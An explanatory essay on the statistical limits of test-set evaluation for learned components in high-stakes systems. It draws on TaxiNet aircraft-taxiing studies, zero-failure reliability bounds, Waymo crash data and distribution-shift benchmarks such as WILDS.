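# Why static test-set evaluation gives limited assurance for learned components in high-stakes deployment

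## What does it mean to say that a test set gives limited assurance?

In a larger system, a learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as explicit rules. Many are neural networks that turn camera images, scans or text into labels, numbers or more text, and they are now used in cars, aircraft and medical devices. Developers usually judge such a component by its score on a fixed set of examples. The score is useful for comparing models, but it is much weaker evidence that the component is safe to rely on where a mistake can injure someone.

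Developers usually start with labelled examples, such as photographs that are each paired with the right answer. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters to reduce a loss function, which measures the component's errors on the training data. Even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct answers on new inputs. Developers therefore keep some labelled examples, called the static test set, out of training and score the finished component on those alone. The score may be an accuracy (the share of right answers) or an average error. This evaluation is pointwise, meaning that it checks one input at a time and leaves everything between the chosen inputs unchecked.

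Assurance requires more than a good score. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) defines it as justified confidence that a component or system has the properties relevant to its use, so somebody has to state those properties. A specification does this by setting out precisely what the component or system must or must not do.

### A taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing, shows how much a test-set score can differ from a specification. A camera on the aircraft's right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A hand-written controller converts these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

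Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, worked with 11,108 test images from their industrial partner. On average the network's estimates were off by 1.185 m for position and 7.86 degrees for heading. The partner's safety requirements were of a different kind: the aircraft must never be more than 8 m from the centreline, which would put it off the taxiway, and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it. An average over images settles neither. The same 1.185 m would result if the network were exactly right on about 85 percent of the images and wrong by 8 m on the rest. (TaxiNet's errors did not fall that way, but the average alone could not rule it out.)

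The requirements for this task also differ in purpose. Asaadi and colleagues, working on a similar system, distinguish a reliability claim, that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, from a safety claim, that it does not veer off the sides of the runway. Staying close to the centreline makes veering off less likely, but an aircraft that strays 3 m from the centreline violates the reliability claim without harming anyone.

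An error and a hazard differ in a similar way. An error is a fault in the component's output, here a gap between the network's estimate and the true position, while a hazard is a situation of the whole system that can lead to harm, such as the aircraft rolling towards the grass. Many errors have no consequence because the controller gets a new estimate with the next image, but others matter a great deal. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five bands and compared true with estimated positions. In 398 images the aircraft was in the outermost band on the left, and for 152 of these the network placed it in the central band. Given that estimate, the controller would not steer back towards the middle. Those 398 images make up less than 4 percent of the test set, so errors on them have little effect on the overall score. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers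 via Reachability Analysis* (2022) attributes some errors near the edge of a runway to the camera capturing only a small part of the runway when the aircraft points away from the centre.

To find out how the errors together affect the aircraft, engineers have to run the whole control loop. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds each, with random weather, time of day and starting position. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since many runs began further out, the researchers allowed ten seconds to get there. The aircraft met this relaxed requirement in 55.2 percent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent. When the researchers repeated the failures they had found using the true position instead of the network's estimate,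 the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures. TaxiNet was a research prototype, so these figures don't show how a finished product would perform.

### The argument of the 2023 call

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), makes the general case against relying on test sets. Developers evaluate learned components input by input against a fixed test set, but the situations a system meets in use, and how often it meets them, can change. A high-stakes system can also run into conditions without precedent. In such cases, NSF wrote, static coverage "provides only limited assurance". NSF thought that proving a system safe on every possible input might be "difficult, if not impossible". Guarantees will therefore often have to rest on systematically generated data from operating environments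 that are realistic yet suitably pessimistic.

Generated conditions still depend on what somebody thought to generate. NSF therefore asked for better ways to monitor systems, including during deployment, for hazards and behaviour that nobody had foreseen. It added that tests of inputs and outputs alone may miss some faults, so researchers may sometimes need to inspect a trained model's internal logic. Whatever method they used, developers were to state the safety guarantee for the whole system precisely and support it with rigorous evidence.

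In its funding call, NSF tied the limits of test sets to unprecedented conditions and did not call test sets worthless. The call contains no experiments, so its claims need support from elsewhere.

Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, joined NSF in the programme, which had a planned budget of $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for about nine projects a year. The programme excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards for eleven projects, including research on detecting data outside the normal range (Wisconsin-Madison), a supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes (Princeton), stress tests of self-driving software (Virginia), and fail-safes for generative AI (Harvard).

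On 26 February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania held a workshop for the funded researchers and specialists in learning theory and language models. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the workshop's report, calls for safety to be a design objective in its own right alongside accuracy, and suggests that industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to monetise. The participants agreed that the meaning of safety depends on context. They also found limits in every way of checking a system. Formal verification proves mathematically that a specification holds for every input in a stated region, but it scales badly. Statistical methods can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates, but has no access to the right answers.

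The participants concluded that testing and simulation provide no formal guarantees and lack adequate measures of coverage, that labelling the data can take manual effort, and that the tests may have little relevance to real deployment. They still called both methods "crucial" for critical systems.

### One failure against many passes

Those judgements are compatible because a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. "The aircraft never leaves the taxiway" is a claim about every run, so a single run in which it does leave disproves the claim. We would expect several hundred good runs if the claim were true, but we would probably also see them if it were false only in some rare circumstance.

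In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a much smaller taxiing network and ran 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud. After 20 seconds the aircraft was within about 1 m of the centreline every time. They then searched for small disturbances to the camera images and found sequences that steered the same aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline.

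The asymmetry is strongest for claims that something never happens. If a specification only limits how often failures may occur, a single failure need not violate it, and a long record of passes provides some evidence, which statisticians can quantify. A failure in a simulator also refutes a claim about real use only if the simulated condition could really arise. Julian and colleagues computed their disturbances to shift the network's output as far as possible, and a sceptic may doubt that rain or dirt on a lens would ever match them. Fremont and colleagues stress that their counterexamples, which include shadows and runway crossings, could easily occur at a real airport, and they contrast these with images altered pixel by pixel.

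### Too small, wrong conditions, or points instead of a region

People who call a test set insufficient may mean that it is too small, that it covers the wrong conditions, or that it checks only individual inputs when the requirement applies to a whole region of inputs. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A test set's size limits the assurance it gives, even if the test images come from exactly the conditions the aircraft will meet. The score is an estimate from a finite sample, so chance alone can make the component look better than it is. Păsăreanu and colleagues warned that this could affect their own figures, and for some of them calculated confidence intervals, which are ranges that allow for chance. More images drawn in the same way would narrow those ranges.

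Adding more images of the same kind to a test set does not help if they were taken under conditions that differ from those in deployment. Păsăreanu and colleagues had to assume that their test images were representative and that the mix of inputs would not change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. Its accuracy on the undivided set had been about 70 percent, which is too low for bright conditions and too high for dark ones.

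Watson and colleagues then put the error rates into a simplified mathematical model of the aircraft, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it started on the line and pointing straight. They calculated the worst-case probability that it would stray too far within 40 time steps. It was 3 percent in bright light, 55 percent in the dark and 31 percent for the pooled data. The pooled figure therefore overstates the risk about tenfold for an operator who taxis only in bright light, and understates it by 24 percentage points for one who taxis only in the dark. Testing on ten times as many images in the same proportions would have left the pooled figure at about 31 percent.

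Even a large test set drawn from the right conditions checks only some of the inputs that a safety requirement covers. For example, "No small disturbance to the image may send the aircraft off the taxiway" applies to every slightly altered version of an image. The network that Julian and colleagues built took images of 8 by 16 pixels. If each of those 128 pixels may be slightly lighter, slightly darker or unchanged, a single image has about 10⁶¹ variants. In one set-up, their search found no failure when it could change each pixel by up to 2.7 percent of the brightness range, but found one at 2.8 percent. There was no sign of this threshold in the 400 successful runs. The search also tried only some of the possible sequences, so finding no failure at 2.7 percent doesn't prove that smaller disturbances are harmless.

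How much each complaint matters depends on the specification. If the specification sets a maximum failure rate, random sampling from the right conditions can in principle test whether the component meets it, and the gaps between test points matter only as far as failures in them add to that rate. If it says that something must never happen within a stated region, a single failure in a gap violates it. NSF's words "pointwise" and "static" cover the complaints about regions and conditions but not the one about size, which software-reliability researchers had been raising about ordinary programs since the early 1990s.

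Size is also the easiest of the three to quantify. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with a performance of 95 or 97 percent, while engineers in safety-critical systems would like error rates of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Error rates of 3 to 5 percent are 30 to 50 million times that. The committee considered the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

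The comparison is rough because benchmarks count wrong answers per image, whereas engineers commonly state such failure rates per hour of operation, and a component's wrong answer is not yet a failure of the system. An aircraft that received one estimate a second at 95 percent accuracy would get a wrong one about every 20 seconds and might still stay on the taxiway all day. The committee therefore wants designers to plan for substantial uncertainty in perception, and Thomas Dietterich, another of its members, said in the same webinar that systems need redundancy and a more reliable backup to switch to. But a test set of TaxiNet's size is far too small to show that a network meets the target. The smallest error rate above zero that 11,108 images can measure is one in 11,108, about 90,000 times one in a billion, so a network could get every image right and still fail tens of thousands of times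 too often.

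## What does a test score establish about how often a component fails?

Suppose TaxiNet had got all 11,108 test images right. If those images are a fair sample of what the camera will see, statisticians can calculate how often it could still fail in use. Assume for now that every test input is drawn independently from actual use, that every label is correct, and that nobody has used the test set before. The failure probability per demand, p, is the chance that the component fails on one input drawn from that use.

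### The zero-failure bound

A component passes one test with probability 1 − p and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely, so a tester who sees such a run can rule out large values of p. To decide how large, the tester picks a small probability α, usually 5 percent, and rejects every p that would make a clean run less likely than α. The remaining values satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ α, which rearranges to

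p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5 percent (95 percent confidence), the bound is nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same bound for automated driving. Lowering α to 0.01 percent raises the bound to about 9.2/n.

Ten thousand tests without a failure support the claim that the component's probability of failure is at most about 0.0003, or one failure in 3,300 inputs. A perfect score on TaxiNet's images would put that upper limit at 0.00027. To support a target of one failure in a billion inputs, a tester needs about 3 billion tests without a failure.

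A component that passes all 10,000 tests may have a failure probability far below the bound of 0.0003, or even zero. Gottschalk and colleagues believe that automated driving could become safer than human driving even though nobody can prove it with this kind of testing. But an operator who has only the test result can't assume that the failure probability is far below the bound. If the component handles a million inputs a day, passing all 10,000 tests is compatible with 300 failures a day.

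A single failure in the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Learned components often fail much more than once, and then a test set of ordinary size is enough to show that they miss a strict target. Lohn (2020) calculated in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that a system processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to reach even aviation's lowest level, one failure per thousand hours, if every wrong answer counts as a failure. The best image classifiers of that time fell so far short that Lohn saw a reliability problem rather than a testing problem. Testing becomes a problem once a component is highly accurate, because showing an accuracy of 0.99999997 would take about 108 million images without an error.

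### A million years of testing

The target of one in a billion comes from civil aviation, which requires that no catastrophic failure be expected during the operational life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) reconstructs the arithmetic. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each of ten subsystems has ten ways to fail catastrophically, each of the hundred failures can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

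In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing such a target would require. They modelled a program as receiving a steady stream of inputs, each with the same small chance of causing a failure. If the program may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. These figures are also optimistic, since one failure is weak evidence about a rate. Under the zero-failure bound, 95 percent confidence would take three times as long, or 3.4 million years on one copy without a failure.

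The result depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. Flight-control software may receive ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a 10-hour mission, so to meet the target its failure probability per input can be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that receives one input a month will usually receive none during the mission, so it can meet the same target with a failure probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per input. At that probability, if each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to see a failure after 16 days. Butler and Finelli found little encouragement in this because designers cannot choose how often a flight-control system needs an input. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and every answer must still be checked.

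Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failing. In their model, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t = t₀, this is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has even odds of failing within the next 1,000. For even odds that the program will run another billion hours without failing, the observer must first see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

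An engineer may have good reasons to trust a program before testing it, such as long experience with similar designs. But if the test is much shorter than the required time to failure, confidence in the program depends almost entirely on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

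### Ways around the arithmetic

Developers who find a failure usually repair the program and test it again, so they might hope to predict its future reliability by extrapolating from its improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight-control target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

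Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing each one improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testers need another long failure-free run to gain confidence that it hasn't. This is a particular problem for learned components, because retraining can change a component's outputs on inputs unrelated to the failure.

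Computers have become much faster and cheaper since 1993. Three billion tests of a tenth of a second each would take about 9.5 years on one computer and three and a half days on a thousand. Testing flight-control software with ten inputs a second would still take the thousand computers about 3,400 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument 20 years on, accept that simulation has made much longer tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test harness, the software that feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, the person or program that judges whether each output is correct. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the oracle overlooks a whole class of failures, further runs with the same oracle will not reduce that chance.

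Littlewood and Strigini also say that their earlier paper set no fixed limit on what testing can show. Other authors had commonly cited it for such a limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini say it would be "absurd" to apply the same limit to every system. How much testing is feasible depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect about it and what they already know about similar systems.

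Redundancy may also reduce the number of tests needed. If a system fails only when two components fail on the same input, and their failures are independent, each component can have a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the pair will still meet the one-in-a-billion target. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, testers would then need about 117,000 tests without a failure for each component, instead of 3 billion for the system.

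But inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for another. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, architectures and starting values on standard collections of small images, and even the most diverse networks' errors had a correlation close to 0.6. At that correlation, two components with a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ each would fail together about 1.9 times in 100,000 inputs, which is 19,000 times the target. The experiments used simple academic tasks, so the correlation may differ for a car's cameras. Networks that worked from different simulated sensors had less correlated errors, but pairing them still gave much less benefit than independence would. A developer who relies on independence would have to demonstrate it, and demonstrating it for very rare failures again takes an enormous amount of data.

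### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driving is a good test of these arguments because fleets of driverless cars have now covered distances that once looked out of reach. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, treated each mile as one test. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads, which is a failure probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet needs

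n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent, 3.9 million miles without an injury would do.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. No comparable total exists for all driverless fleets, because other companies don't have to disclose their mileage (ConsumerAffairs, *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*).

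The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. Over the whole distance, Waymo had about 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes 96 events to estimate a rate to within 20 percent, so 180 crashes are enough for a somewhat more precise estimate. The company also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of a 95 percent interval around it would mean a reduction of roughly 85 percent.

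The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. In Waymo's data, the reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is 100 percent. According to an earlier company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), a typical driver would have had roughly 1.2 such crashes there, and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time.

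At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to separate them. Even with no deaths, that mileage would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for showing that the fleet is no worse than the average. With even one death, the evidence would be much weaker, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no more than one death over that distance about 20 percent of the time. The national rate is only a rough benchmark here because it includes motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

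Showing an improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. Waymo says it now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at 4 million, covering that distance would take over 50 years. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect. By the same formula, which is rough for so few deaths, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo could reach in about four more years. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot establish safety through driving alone was mainly about evidence before release. A fleet in service can eventually collect the evidence, but the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime.

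Waymo chose the outcomes and calculated the human benchmarks itself, but it publishes the data and uses crash reports that it must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US car insurers, made its own comparison using about 50 million earlier miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the results for crashes that a person would normally report to the police: 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure. In Austin, the IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

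Waymo and its critics also disagree about the right comparison. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. This seems reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but a buyer can't use the comparison to judge whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car. None of the cities has much snow, so the figures don't measure how well the cars drive in it.

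Waymo also approves new software releases over time, so the 271 million miles cover multiple versions of the driving software. The zero-failure bound applies to a component with a fixed p. Pooling the miles therefore requires assuming that later versions are at least as safe as earlier ones, which is plausible but can't be established from the total. Waymo uses a separate safety case, rather than the comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

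### Why 10,000 images may count for less

The bound of 3/n relied on independent inputs, correct labels and a fresh test set. Developers often have none of these.

A car's camera may record 20 to 30 frames a second, and consecutive frames show almost the same scene. A component that handles one frame correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too, so the second frame adds little evidence. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h and recording 25 frames a second collects 10,000 frames in less than seven minutes, over about 5.6 km. Counting only one frame every ten metres leaves about 560, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.0003 to about 0.005.

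Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that direct evidence about fatal perception errors would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, allowing for correlation between frames and requiring cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. They acknowledge that several inputs are guesses, but even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the labelling would cost €12 billion.

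Wrong labels limit what a test can show, however many images it uses. A tester compares answers with labels, and so measures how often the component agrees with the labellers. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect component scores 99 percent, while a component that repeats every labelling mistake scores 100 percent and is wrong on 1 in 100 inputs. Such shared mistakes are quite likely when the same people labelled the training data. In the worst case, the tester has to add the rate of wrong labels to the bound, so 10,000 tests with no observed failures and 1 percent wrong labels only show that p is below about 1.03 percent. A claim of one failure in a billion would need labels that are almost that reliable. The doubt that Littlewood and Strigini raised about the oracle in simulation therefore applies to any labelled test set.

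Reusing a test set weakens the evidence because developers tend to keep the model with the best score, and the best score is partly luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a margin of error that holds for any accuracy. For one model and n test examples, the 95 percent margin is

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

which is about 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples. If developers compare 1,000 models and want all the scores to be within the margin at once, they have to divide the 0.05 by 1,000. The margin then grows to about 2.3 points.

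That effect is often small when developers are choosing between models, but it is larger for a claim about rare failures. If 1,000 models each have a true failure probability of 0.0005, well above the bound of 0.0003 that 10,000 tests without a failure are supposed to guarantee, each has a 0.7 percent chance of passing every test. About seven of them can be expected to do so. To allow for the selection, the developers have to raise the bound from 3/n to about 9.9/n, or from 0.0003 to 0.001. This correction assumes that they fixed all 1,000 models in advance. If they look at each score before deciding what to build next, they can gradually fit their choices to the test set, and the correction is no longer valid. The simplest remedy is to set aside some test data and use it once, on the final component.

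### When testing alone is enough

The number of failure-free tests needed depends on the target failure rate and follows from the zero-failure bound. Lohn lists the four levels that the general safety standard IEC 61508 sets for rarely used systems, from one failure in 10 uses to one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini give two stricter examples from British nuclear power stations.

| Target failure probability per demand | Where it comes from | Tests needed without a failure, at 95 percent confidence |
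|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | IEC 61508, lowest level | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | IEC 61508, second-highest level | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | IEC 61508, highest level | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Protection system of Sizewell B | about 30 million |
| 1 in a billion | Protection system of the proposed UK EPR reactor | about 3 billion |

Rushby considers statistical testing feasible down to about 10⁻⁴ and notes that engineers have used it on the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini would insist that this judgement is about typical systems, and that testing can go below this limit where tests are easy to run and a trustworthy oracle exists. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability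 this way is very difficult.

Modest targets can still matter. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons are quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients. If a hospital would accept one failure in 1,000 from some component of such a robot, a test of 10,000 cases could show that the component meets that target, even if it failed four of them.

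To establish how often the component fails, the developers would have to draw the test cases at random from the operations the robot will actually perform, have people they trust judge the results, and leave the component unchanged afterwards. The hospital's mix of patients and procedures would also have to stay much the same, because a bound on the failure rate calculated for one mix of inputs does not apply to another.

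## What happens when operating conditions differ from the test data?

Operating conditions are the situations and inputs a system meets in use, and how often it meets each. They can differ from the test data because, for example, winter arrives, a hospital buys a new scanner or an airport repaints its lines. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift. When a shift introduces conditions missing from the test set, more test data of the old kind cannot make up for their absence.

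### A floor that more tests cannot lower

Suppose that a share ε of the inputs in use comes from conditions absent from the test set. If the component fails with probability p_test in the tested conditions and p_new in the absent ones, its failure rate in use is

p_use = (1 − ε) · p_test + ε · p_new

Testing puts an upper limit on p_test and leaves p_new unknown. A guaranteed bound therefore has to allow for the worst case, p_new = 1. After n tests without a failure, the zero-failure bound gives

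p_use ≤ (1 − ε) · 3/n + ε

Suppose unfamiliar conditions make up a fraction ε = 0.001 of operating time, or about nine hours a year for a component that runs around the clock. Ten thousand tests without a failure then support an upper bound of 0.0013 on the failure probability, and three billion support a bound of 0.001000001. No number of tests brings the bound below 0.001, so even a target of one failure in 10,000 is out of reach. To support a target of one in a billion, engineers would have to know that unfamiliar conditions take up less than about three hundredths of a second a year.

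A few tests in the right place do much more. If testers collect 300 examples from the new conditions and the component handles all of them, p_new is at most about 0.01. The contribution of those conditions to the failure rate then falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, a hundredfold improvement that billions of further tests in the old conditions could not deliver. (Relying on two 95 percent bounds at once reduces the overall confidence, to 90 percent at worst.)

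The problem would not arise if the testers had drawn their inputs at random from actual use. A condition that makes up 0.1 percent of use would then appear about ten times in 10,000 images, and the zero-failure bound already allows for conditions the sample missed by chance. The term ε matters for conditions the sampling could not reach, such as next winter or a hospital that has not bought the product yet. Developers can shrink ε by stating an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and keeping the system inside it. This requires a way to detect when conditions have left that range.

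Small changes in operating conditions can make a learned component perform much worse, so assuming that it fails on every unfamiliar input is less pessimistic than it may seem. The National Academies describe a drone controller that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a slight change to the racetrack, human champions easily outperformed it.

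### Carrying a result over to new conditions

Statisticians have two standard ways to turn a result for one mix of inputs into a claim about another. One is to reweight the test results. If q(x) is how often an input x occurs in use and p(x) is how often it occurs in the test, each test result receives the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and the weighted average of the failures estimates the failure rate in use. TaxiNet's accuracies on bright and dark images show how this works. For an airport where 90 percent of taxiing happens in bright light, reweighting predicts an accuracy of 0.9 × 91.25 + 0.1 × 53.87, or about 87.5 percent.

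This prediction depends on three assumptions. The testers must know how often each condition occurs at the new airport. The network must perform as well on dark images there as on dark images in the test set. And every condition at the airport must appear in the test set. If it sometimes snows there and the test set contains no snow, p(x) is zero for those images and the weight is undefined.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable when a condition is merely scarce in the test data. Suppose that rain at night makes up 10 percent of use but appears in only ten test images. Even if the network gets all ten right, its failure rate in those conditions could be as high as 26 percent, which alone adds 2.6 percentage points to the bound on its overall failure rate.

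The other way is to measure how far apart the two mixes are. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the usual form of the bound for a model f, an original mix D and a new mix D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

Here acc is the accuracy and d is a distance such as total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any one set of cases. The bound needs no assumption about how the network behaves, but it is usually very loose. TaxiNet's overall accuracy of about 70 percent implies that roughly 43 percent of the test images were bright. At the airport with 90 percent bright images, the distance is therefore at least 0.47, so the bound allows any accuracy from 23 to 100 percent.

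In the example with ε = 0.001, the distance between the mixes is 0.001 if the new conditions never resemble the old ones, so the bound gives the same floor. If two hospitals stain tissue so differently that anyone could tell their slides apart, the distance is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out any accuracy. Theorists have proposed distances that ignore differences irrelevant to the kind of classifier being used. Miller and colleagues point out that bounds based on these distances still predict the new accuracy well only when it must be close to the old accuracy.

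Neither method works for conditions that nobody has recorded. Testers need examples from the new conditions to estimate the weights or the distance, and to check whether the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed. Once they have labelled examples, they can score the component on them directly. Before then, an engineer may have good physical reasons to think that a new runway resembles the old ones, but the test set provides no evidence that it does.

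### How much accuracy drops in practice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for about ten years. They tried to make the new data as similar to the original as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and gave the original labelling instructions to workers on the same crowdsourcing platform. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images.

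The best ImageNet model scored 82.9 percent on the original images (95 percent confidence interval 82.5 to 83.2) and 72.2 percent on the new ones. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, but its error rate nearly tripled.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidates for the new test set, the models almost exactly regained their original scores. A small difference in how people select photographs was thus enough to move the results more than ten points outside the confidence interval. Overfitting to the old test images over years of reuse explains the drops less well.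 It should have made newer models lose the most, because their developers had more old scores to learn from, but newer models tended to lose less, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

Changes of place, time or population can have larger effects. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. These are five of their results:

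| Task | What changes | Score in familiar conditions | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Detecting wheat heads in photographs | New places and times | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
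| Completing computer code | New code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Drops like these may occur simply because the new examples are harder. For the satellite images, Koh and colleagues checked this by also training a model on data that included the later years. It scored 48.6 percent on the same images where the ordinary model scored 32.3 percent, so the images themselves were not too hard. They had no such control for the tumour slides, where they compared different hospitals. They also chose datasets because the drops were large. Several others they examined, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations, showed no appreciable drop. WILDS shows that large drops happen in realistic settings, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

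The tumour dataset has 455,954 images, but they come from only five hospitals, so the effective sample size for predicting performance at a sixth is closer to five. Even if a component did well at five randomly chosen hospitals, the zero-failure bound on the share of hospitals where it falls short would be 45 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 randomly chosen hospitals with no failures, however many slides each supplies.

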